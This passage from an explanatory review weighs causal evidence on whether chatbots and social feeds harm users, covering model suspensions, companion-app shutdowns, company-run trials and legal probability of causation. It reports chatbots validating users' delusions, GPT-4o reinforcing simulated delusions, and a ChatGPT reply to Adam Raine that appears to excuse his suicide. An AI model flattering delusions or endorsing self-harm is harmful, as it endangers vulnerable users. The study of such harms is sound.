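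Hua found that the merge rate changed by −0.9 points after five ordinary model upgrades, with a much narrower interval (−1.9 to +0.2). This result supports the paper's conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about cause because developers chose whether to switch.

A merge is also a limited measure of good work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so the outcome mostly reflects whether developers were satisfied with their own code. The suspension estimate uses only about 7% of the pull requests these developers opened at the time, because most of the pull requests did not credit Claude. If developers gave different kinds of task to other tools during the suspension, the comparison would reflect that change too.

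The same design would work for a study of harm. It compares two versions of a system for the same people, on dates they did not choose, which is close to the comparison a court or regulator wants when judging a product's design. The result can't be extended to harm, because a model could have no effect on merged code and a large effect on delusions. Researchers would need health measurements from before, during and after the suspension, and far more than 297 people to detect a rare crisis. Nineteen days might also be too short to detect a harm that builds up over months.

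### GPT-4o's replacement and retirement

GPT-4o is the obvious candidate for a natural experiment because it reinforced simulated users' delusions more than GPT-5 did in tests by Kirgis and colleagues. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after users protested. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

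Neither date provides a clean comparison. ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o at the same time, so no similar group kept it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that OpenAI restored it for paying users after the first removal. Researchers could compare them with free users, but the people most attached to GPT-4o could pay to get it back, so users would again be choosing their own group. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever one the user had selected, so someone with access to GPT-4o may not have received it in the conversations that matter most for harm.

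In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise around GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. But the researchers' statistical model allowed trends to change only on the dates of 12 major releases, so a change that began a few weeks earlier or later would appear to start on one of those dates. The researchers also note that ChatGPT's memory feature arrived in April 2024, and they make no formal causal claim.

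In the week after GPT-5's launch, 27% of posts were complaints about a version of the product, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment, whereas OpenAI had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social and emotional conversation. Dai and colleagues treat this gap as some evidence of how large the impact was. It suggests that a small share of use mattered a lot to some people. However, people post about what upsets them, so the gap is weak evidence of how many users were affected and no evidence of whether GPT-4o had been good for them.

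### Disruptions of companion apps

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a pattern across many such events. They listed 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new age limits and model changes. For the 19 disruptions with a clear date and enough Reddit activity, they collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before the event to 14 days after it.

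They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later data depart from it. Software classified each post by whether its language resembled anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thinking. For a given day, the model is roughly

log-odds of distressed language = baseline + earlier trend + control forums + θ + ψ × days since the event.

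The last two terms apply only after the event, where θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in slope. The control forums, which discuss films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help account for events that affected Reddit more widely.

The table gives the immediate change in odds for an average event, and the further difference when the event removed or restricted a way users had related to their companion.

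| Language in posts | Average event | Further difference if it cut off a way of relating |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | None detected |
| Stress | +6% | +12% |
| Suicidal thinking | +12% | +46% |
| Depression | None detected | +10% |
| Loneliness | None detected | +35% |

If 2% of a forum's posts had contained suicidal language, a 12% rise in the odds would take that to about 2.2%. The 95% interval for the 12% estimate runs from about −1% to +25%. Do and colleagues still counted the rise as a finding because they limited the expected share of findings with the wrong sign, instead of requiring every interval to exclude zero.

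The choice of events probably exaggerates the average. The researchers included an event only if users lost access to a companion altogether or if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. The results therefore do not describe a typical product update, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

They also measured forums rather than following individuals, so the share of distressed posts can rise when contented users stop posting or upset users arrive, even if nobody's health changes. The software may also misclassify the language of protest and mourning as a symptom, since its suicide classifier was trained on posts from a forum for suicidal people.

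Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect on users. The companions remained available, but according to Do and colleagues' account of that research, users felt that the identity they knew was gone, and some mourned their companions. A company can evidently cause distress by changing a companion without shutting it down.

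### When users choose the starting date

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after people start using an AI companion, which is closer to what parents and courts care about. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

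The researchers then used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on earlier activity and language, and compared people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups: people who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants, or neither. In a difference-in-differences analysis, suicidal language increased more among Replika users than in any comparison group, by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.61 in the paper's percentage units. Loneliness and depression also increased more.

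The method is broadly the same as Hua's, but this evidence is much weaker because no outside event determined when people started using a companion. Several people whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had turned to one because they were lonely, and one had lost a partner. Suppose 5% of a man's posts express loneliness until a break-up, which on its own would raise the share to 8% for the following year. He installs Replika the same week, and the share rises only to 7%. If the comparison group's share stays the same, the difference-in-differences estimate is that Replika raised his share by 2 points, when it actually lowered it by 1.

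Matching on the previous year's average cannot correct for one terrible week, because a single week hardly changes that average. The researchers also checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but that check would not detect a break-up in the week a user started.

The study also treats the date of someone's first post in a Replika forum as the date they started using the app, though they may have started months earlier. Some people may have first posted in February 2023 to protest the loss of erotic role-play, and the study would then count their distress at losing a feature as an effect of starting to use Replika. Relying on people who wrote "my Replika" also tends to leave out those who tried the app briefly and stopped.

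### Italy's ChatGPT ban and short outages

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues in general for studying sudden losses of access like this one, because they affect all users at once, whereas people choose when to adopt a tool.

Even so, two analyses of the ban by the same researchers reached different conclusions. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two business days. The drop was in releases of finished software by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Three other measures of these developers' activity showed no clear change.

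The revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used different measures of output. It found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, while less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. The reversal is a good reason for researchers to choose their outcome measure before looking at the data.

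GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, remained available during the ban, and searches for VPNs, which can get around a ban by disguising a user's country, increased. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore describe their result as the effect of banning ChatGPT, not of removing AI coding tools in general. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the ban to study share prices, and found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed others by about 9%. That measures what investors expected the ban to cost firms, which may differ from its actual effect on people's work.

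Outages are shorter than bans but more frequent, so researchers can average over several. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025), Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell significantly during the outages, and the researchers checked the news for other services that had failed at the same times, according to a summary by SMU, their university in Singapore.

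*AIDA* (2026) describes a registry of 709 disruptions across 17 AI providers. During OpenAI outages, releases of new automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain fell by about a third. This result did not change after accounting for simultaneous failures at cloud companies. In a related analysis, releases roughly doubled in the period after an outage, so people seem to have postponed much of the work.

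Researchers could use a two-hour outage to learn whether people who cannot reach a chatbot at night contact a helpline or a friend instead, but two hours is far too short to show whether the chatbot has made them depressed.

### How the comparison can fail

Character.AI's age ban comes closer to a usable test of harm. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by late November, while adults kept it. Researchers could compare how the health of 17-year-old and 18-year-old users changed after the ban. The two groups should be fairly similar, apart from those who lied about their age.

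Other changes at the same time could still mislead researchers. If many of the 18-year-olds had just left home for university, that might explain changes in their moods. The Fable 5 study had a similar problem because access returned within days of the release of another Anthropic model and the 4 July holiday. To reduce this risk, *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) uses only seven days on each side of an event, but a study with such a short window would miss any harm that develops slowly.

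Users may also react to a ban before it takes effect. Character.AI gave about a month's notice and first limited teenagers to two hours a day, so some may have left early and others may already have been upset in early November. If researchers used those weeks as the baseline, the baseline would include any distress the announcement had already caused, and they would underestimate the ban's effect.

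The teenagers could also switch to another companion app, in which case the study would estimate the effect of Character.AI compared with that app. This may be the right comparison for a regulator deciding whether to restrict one app, but a small effect would not mean that companion apps in general are harmless. During the Fable 5 suspension, 74.6% of the affected developers' pull requests that credited Claude named Opus 4.8, so Hua was comparing two capable models from one company.

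Finally, the event may affect the comparison group. An 18-year-old whose younger friends lose the app may spend more time with them, or more time comforting them. Similarly, developers who moved to Opus 4.8 could have slowed it down for those already using it. Hua points out that a slowdown would cancel out if it affected both groups equally, but not otherwise.

### Distress at losing a system

Even a perfect study of a sudden loss would not establish whether a product had harmed its users, because the effect of losing a product is not the reverse of the effect of having had it. Suppose two people lose the same companion and their distress is scored, with higher scores meaning worse distress.

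| | If they had never used it | If they had kept it | Two weeks after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Ben | 13 | 10 | 14 |

Losing the companion raises both distress scores by 4 points, but having it had raised Anna's by 4 and lowered Ben's by 3. A study of the shutdown would find the same effect for both, because it provides no information about the first column. People can be distressed by losing something whether it was making them ill or keeping them well.

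Neither a company nor its critics can therefore cite users' grief as proof that its companion had helped or harmed them. The distress in companion forums is also compatible with Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, in which two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness, because the volunteers mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and knew they would get it back.

The distress is still a harm, and the company partly caused it by withdrawing the product. Studies of disruptions are most useful for deciding how to withdraw a product. Do and colleagues found a larger immediate rise in lonely language when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an older model (49% higher odds than when they offered some). This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 19 events, and companies that offer help may differ in other ways.

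To learn what a product does to new users, researchers need events that give people access to it. Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI writing tool in different countries at different times, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from the United States, Britain and Canada with those from Australia. If a companion app launched in one country six months before another, researchers could compare users' health in the same way, without anyone losing a companion. They would have to start measuring before the launch, which is hard unless companies publish release dates in advance.

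## Studies run with the company's cooperation

A company can learn what its product does by randomly assigning its users to different versions, without waiting for a ban or an outage. Outside researchers who work with the company can run some of these experiments too. They can change the feed on every device, including the phones that browser extensions cannot reach, or switch off a chatbot's memory while keeping the model the same.

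Researchers working with a company can also use its logs to see what the system showed people, including what they ignored. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a study of Facebook that used logs covering 208 million US adults. For each link to political news, the researchers compared the people who could have seen it, the people who did, and the people who clicked or reacted. Liberal and conservative audiences were further apart at each stage than at the one before.

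Scale matters most for studying rare harms. These experiments need tens of thousands of people in each group, which would be a tiny share of a large platform's users. The company would still need surveys or health records to learn who had a crisis, because its logs record only what people do on the product.

Companies rarely agree to such experiments, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

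### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The best-known example began in early 2020, when researchers at Meta (then called Facebook) approached two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, about studying how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Fifteen more academics joined them. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta's staff handled the raw data. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the papers' content. Facebook (2020) also promised that the team would register its plans in advance and share de-identified data, and it invited an outside observer to comment publicly on the process.

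*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a chronological feed replaces the ranking algorithm. The researchers recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the other participants kept the usual ranking.

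People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform each day than people with the usual ranking (37% more than the average US user, compared with 73% more). The chronological feed also changed the content they saw.

| Kind of post | Share of Facebook feed | Change when chronological | Share of Instagram feed | Change when chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
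| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, how far apart people were on the issues, or how much they disliked the other party. In other experiments in the project, removing reshared posts or cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the same result from removing political adverts for six weeks, in a study of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

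These results are strong evidence that three months of a different feed, in the middle of an election, does not change most people's politics much. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm had never changed them, because the participants had used the platforms for years and the experiment only switched the ranking off. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found an effect from switching an algorithm on but not from switching it off. The chronological feed also contained more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones, which could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. The participants were also unusual. In the experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3% of the 14.6 million people who saw the invitation agreed to take part. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the whole user population, but weighting helps only with traits they had measured.

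### The emergency changes

Facebook's ranking that autumn differed somewhat from its usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed, known as "break glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper did not report them. Using a separate set of data on links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. A University College Dublin press release describes this as a cut in views of misinformation, but the figure is a fall in the share of news views going to outlets with poor records for accuracy, and it includes views of their true stories.

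Guess and colleagues replied that their comparison was still valid, although the results might apply less widely. *Science*, which had published the paper, ran an editorial warning that the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the estimands are written out:

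effect in autumn 2020 = E[Y(chronological)] − E[Y(the ranking Facebook used that autumn)];

effect in ordinary times = E[Y(chronological)] − E[Y(Facebook's ordinary ranking)].

The findings of Guess and colleagues hold for autumn 2020. Users had been randomly assigned to keep or lose the ranked feed before Meta changed it, so the two groups stayed comparable. But Bagchi and colleagues are right that the findings may not apply to ordinary times, which most readers wanted to know about. Guess and colleagues encouraged the broader interpretation by concluding in their 2023 paper that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation.

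As a rough estimate, suppose the emergency measures lowered the share of untrustworthy content in ranked feeds by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect chronological feeds. Without the measures, the ranked share would have been 2.6 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 3.4%. The chronological share was about 4.4%, so switching to a chronological feed would have raised the share by about 28%, less than half the reported 69%. Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

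The real correction might be smaller or larger, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the 24% comes from a before-and-after comparison with no unaffected group. If untrustworthy outlets published more after the election, the measures had a larger effect than 24%. The correction also depends on what each measure did, since demoting a post changes only the ranked feed, whereas deleting it also changes the chronological feed. Outsiders can't sort the 63 changes this way because Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of them.

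Even the academics inside the project did not receive more details of the measures when they asked Meta for them. For *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) instead pieced together a timeline from leaks and journalism. They estimated that the most intensive period ran from 9 October to 10 December, which covered about two thirds of the experiment. They also found that the number of widely shared false posts fell by about 90% between July and December. They had no control group, but false political posts would be unlikely to decline on their own as an election approached.

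Researchers could compare the two groups' feeds separately for the two weeks before 9 October, because random assignment holds on every day of an experiment. That would estimate the difference in exposure under something closer to the ordinary ranking, but it would not settle the question about attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues' evidence concerns what people saw, and nobody knows whether three months of comparison with an ordinary feed would have given a different result for polarisation.

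### Independence by permission

The outside observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that it should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". In Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), however, Guess calls the project a successful model.

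Wagner gave his reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the research, and the academics could not hold raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that the answer was no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

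Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to produce the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those papers first. Experiments are quicker to analyse, which was an innocent reason to start with them. But the first headlines were largely about how little Facebook had changed people's politics, and at least 13 other papers were still to come. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that its platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond what the papers showed, and pointed out that no serious researcher claims social media is the only cause.

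The most consequential restriction was probably that Meta would not let the academics invent new versions of the feed, as some had wanted to. They could test removing things Facebook already had, but not whether a better feed was possible. Piccardi and colleagues ran the missing kind of test on X, where they reordered users' feeds. Needing Meta's permission did not bias the experiments it approved, but it helped determine which questions the researchers could answer.

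### OpenAI and MIT

The closest equivalent for chatbots is a pair of studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025. One was a randomised trial, first published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days in one of nine ways, each combining one of three forms of conversation (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or their choice). They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

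Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT was the reason. It can compare the nine conditions with one another, but a summary of the later version of the paper by Fang and colleagues reports no overall differences between them.

Most of the publicity was about the finding that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so this is a correlation within an experiment, and confounding remains possible even though they accounted for how lonely people were at the start. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. Use was also light, at a little over five minutes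 a day on average and under half an hour for the heaviest user, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours at a time.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that voice was associated with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration". But the assigned condition can change how long people use the system, so adjusting for duration can undo the randomisation.

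Suppose one group of users chats by text and another by voice, half of each group is lonely, and neither text nor voice affects loneliness. In the text group, lonely people chat for ten minutes a day and the rest for five. Voice is more entertaining, so everyone in the voice group chats for ten. Among people who chat for ten minutes, everyone in the text group is lonely, but only half of the voice group is. Voice appears to protect people from loneliness, but it has only led those who aren't lonely to chat for longer.

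### What ordinary users do

Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT's ordinary users. They used software to run yes-or-no tests on more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or the chatbot using a pet name, and no person read the text. They compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, with a random sample of that mode's users. Emotional signs were more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

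OpenAI did not randomise anything in its platform study, but the results can be compared with those of the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random. In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations on the platform, most of the tests for emotional signs came out positive three to ten times as often for voice as for text. In the trial, text users showed more emotional signs per message, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration*. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Part of the reversal could also come from the counting on the platform, where one positive message was enough to mark a whole conversation, which makes long conversations look more emotional. The platform figures alone would have made voice look far more emotionally engaging than it was in the trial.

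The study also surveyed 4,076 users, of whom 1,743 were power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most did not. Users chose whether to respond, and the invitation appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The survey may therefore have missed many of the people it was meant to study.

Anthropic has since allowed academics to help design an analysis of its traffic. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 249,834 conversations, sampled at random from people using Claude's website on free and paid consumer plans. Random sampling avoids the selection bias of donated records. The academics proposed themes, such as friction between user and chatbot or how much was at stake in the task, and Anthropic's staff then used Clio, the company's privacy-preserving tool, to analyse the conversations.

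It does not make the labels accurate. The paper supports its categories partly by showing that conversations are well spread across the possible labels, using a measure called normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) ÷ ln k,

where k is the number of labels and each p is the share of conversations with that label. H is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are equally common. The category for how users engaged with Claude's output scored 0.80. This does show that the labels are not all the same, but software that assigned them at random would score close to 1. Only a comparison with people's own readings of the conversations can show whether a label is right.

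Analyses like these are the best available evidence on exposure because they cover what real users do without relying on volunteers, but they cannot establish whether that exposure affects users' outcomes.

### Results that stay inside the company

The published studies are the ones that companies allowed outsiders to see. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts suing Meta. The filings describe a 2020 internal study, code-named Project Mercury, in which Meta worked with Nielsen to test the effect of giving up Facebook. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filings, Meta ended the work without publishing it and attributed the results to negative media coverage of the company. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

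Meta's objection is plausible. As in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, participants' expectations may have affected their answers. But the same weakness affects every experiment of this type, including one that Meta helped to publish. As part of the election project, researchers offered a random group $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and offered a control group $25 to leave for one week. Iyer reports that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram was not significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The Facebook effect is small, but it is in the same direction as the unpublished study's result. The weakness is easy to explain, so it was a reason to publish that study with a warning rather than withhold it.

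Selective publication can mislead people even if every published paper is correct. Suppose a company tests 20 features, finds that four of them harm users, and publishes the other 16 results. A reviewer could check all 16 papers, find no errors, and still conclude that the product is harmless. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that companies have an incentive to withhold evidence of harm because it can lead to regulation that reduces profits.

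Company funding creates a milder version of the problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* discloses that OpenAI funds other mental health research by two of the paper's researchers, and states that the company had no role in the study. Such disclosures let readers judge the study, but they don't show which projects researchers never proposed for fear of losing a funder.

### Conditions for a credible joint study

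Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results, stops them from picking whichever outcome looks best. The plan should also state the baseline, including the version of the product that the control group will use. The election team registered its plans but could not keep the baseline fixed. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, companies do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was under study could improve its feed for the duration of the study.

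A log of product changes would guard against this. It would need to record the date of each change, what changed, and whether the change reached the treatment group, the control group or both. The company could keep the log confidential until the experiment ended. Researchers could then estimate the effect separately before and after each important change, instead of reporting an average over several versions of the product.

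Researchers need a contract that gives them the right to publish before anyone knows the results. The election academics had this right for every study that Meta had approved. It would not have helped with an experiment like Project Mercury, which had no outside authors to insist on publication. A public register that listed each experiment on the day it began would at least let outsiders notice when a study's results never appeared.

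Finally, other researchers need to be able to repeat the analysis. The election project has deposited de-identified data and code in an archive at the University of Michigan, where researchers with ethical approval can apply to check the findings or study elections further. This makes errors in the statistics easier to find, but it helps less with errors in the measurements. Many of those measurements came from Meta. For example, the company's software predicted which participants were conservative, and its fact-checking programme determined which posts counted as false.

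Researchers still disagree about how serious this is. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject the charge that they let an industry partner control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that relying on a platform's classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, whoever chose to use them. The two positions are compatible, since academics can freely choose a measure they cannot check. If an archive included a random sample of the original posts or conversations, approved outside researchers could label the sample themselves under secure conditions and estimate how often the company's software was wrong.

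## From an average effect to one person's harm

Even a perfect experiment measures an average effect, but a court has to decide whether the system harmed one particular person. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 3 in 1,000 people have a crisis within a year if they use a chatbot, compared with 2 in 1,000 if they do not. The chatbot raises the risk, but when a user has a crisis, the trial cannot show whether that person would have had one anyway.

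### The probability of necessity

What a court would like to know is the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that someone who used the system and came to harm would have escaped the harm without it. In the notation of potential outcomes,

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | used the system, Y(1) = 1).

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out how closely data can pin this down. Let p₁ be the risk with the system and p₀ the risk without it. If nothing confounds exposure, as in a randomised trial, then

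max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁.

With risks of 3 and 2 per 1,000, the lower bound is (3 − 2) ÷ 3 = 1/3 and the upper bound is 1. The range is wide because different populations would produce the same trial result. The table shows three such populations of 1,000 people each.

| | Crisis either way | Crisis only with the chatbot | Crisis only without it | No crisis either way | PN |
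|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prevents no crises | 2 | 1 | 0 | 997 | 1/3 |
| Chatbot prevents one | 1 | 2 | 1 | 996 | 2/3 |
| Chatbot prevents two | 0 | 3 | 2 | 995 | 1 |

In every row, three people have a crisis with the chatbot and two without it, so no trial, however large, could distinguish the rows. PN is exactly 1/3 only if the chatbot never prevents a crisis. That assumption may be reasonable for a poison, but it is doubtful for a chatbot that sometimes persuades people to get help.

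Evidence that the chatbot prevents some crises can therefore weaken a company's defence. If the overall risks stay at 3 and 2 per 1,000, the chatbot must cause an additional crisis for each one it prevents. A company that proved its chatbot prevented a crisis for one user in 1,000 would raise PN from 1/3 to 2/3 for each user who came to harm.

The lower bound can also be written as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, p₁ ÷ p₀. It exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2, and courts have often used an RR above 2 as a test of legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl point out that this is a conservative reading of "more probable than not". In the example, RR is only 1.5, but PN could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, so a relative risk below 2 does not rule out that the product probably caused the harm.

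Confounding can bias the same rule heavily in the plaintiff's favor. In the earlier example of a harmless chatbot that attracted vulnerable people, heavy users had crises at 3.2 times the rate of everyone else. The formula would put PN at at least 69%, although the true value was zero.

### Narrowing the range

Researchers can get tighter bounds by measuring people's traits, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half the people in the trial were teenagers and half were adults. The teenagers' risk was 4 per 1,000 with the chatbot and 1 without it, and the adults' risk was 2 with it and 3 without. The averages are still 3 and 2, but PN is now at least 3/4 for a teenager who had a crisis, while the lower bound for an adult is zero. Across both groups, the lower bound rises from 1/3 to 1/2. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal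 Diagrams* (2026) also narrows the range, using incomplete knowledge of what causes what.

Combining a trial with records of ordinary use can help even more. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a Mr A, who died after choosing to take a drug. In the manufacturer's trial, 16 per 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 per 1,000 without it, which looks like a minor risk. Outside the trial, half of all patients took the drug. Of those, 2 per 1,000 died, compared with 28 per 1,000 of the patients who avoided it. The lower bound becomes

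PN ≥ [P(death) − p₀] ÷ P(took the drug and died) = (0.015 − 0.014) ÷ 0.001 = 1.

According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Outside the trial, the patients who avoided it account for all 14 of those deaths, because they are half the population and die at a rate of 28 per 1,000. None of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, so it must have killed Mr A. The trial alone would have given a lower bound of only 12.5% on the probability that the drug killed him.

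Tian and Pearl made up these numbers for their example, and chance errors in real data would make the answer less precise. The example still shows why a company can't dismiss an individual claim just by citing a trial with a small average effect. The method can also work in a company's favour, since the same formula gives a lower bound of zero instead of 69% for the harmless chatbot. To use it, researchers would need a trial and health records from the same population of users.

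### What a transcript adds

Unlike a trial, a transcript concerns the person in question. When Adam Raine worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT replied "that doesn't mean you owe them survival", according to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026). The paper also states that ChatGPT did not encourage him to seek professional help, whereas OpenAI says it did so more than 100 times. The full transcript could settle that disagreement, but it could not show what would have happened to him without ChatGPT.

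A transcript can still change the probability. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of caused crises with such a transcript ÷ share of other crises with such a transcript).

If PN, the probability that the chatbot caused the crisis, starts at 1/3, the odds are 1 to 2. Suppose similar passages appear in 90% of the crises that chatbots cause and 30% of those that would have happened anyway. The odds then become 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. But if despairing users get such passages equally often in both kinds of case, the probability stays at 1/3, even if the passage is shocking.

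Nobody can measure those two shares directly, since that would require knowing which crises the chatbot had caused. Readers have to judge from the content. If a boy writes that he will tell his mother tonight and the chatbot talks him out of it, he probably would have told her otherwise. A cruder or more frightening reply that he ignored might be much weaker evidence that the chatbot affected what happened.

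### The 185 reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* examines individual accounts from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or someone else's. The Human Line Project gathered the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at King's College London screened 237 responses and discarded duplicates and those with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians coded each account for delusions, the chatbot's behaviour and the consequences, and a third rater settled disagreements.

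| Coded as present | First-hand | Second-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |

Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide. Relatives reported more loss of insight. The researchers suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognise it, which would explain the difference, but relatives may also have reported more severe cases.

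The clinicians often disagreed on the points that matter most for causation. They suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of the accounts, but their chance-corrected agreement on this was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on delusions was 0.52.

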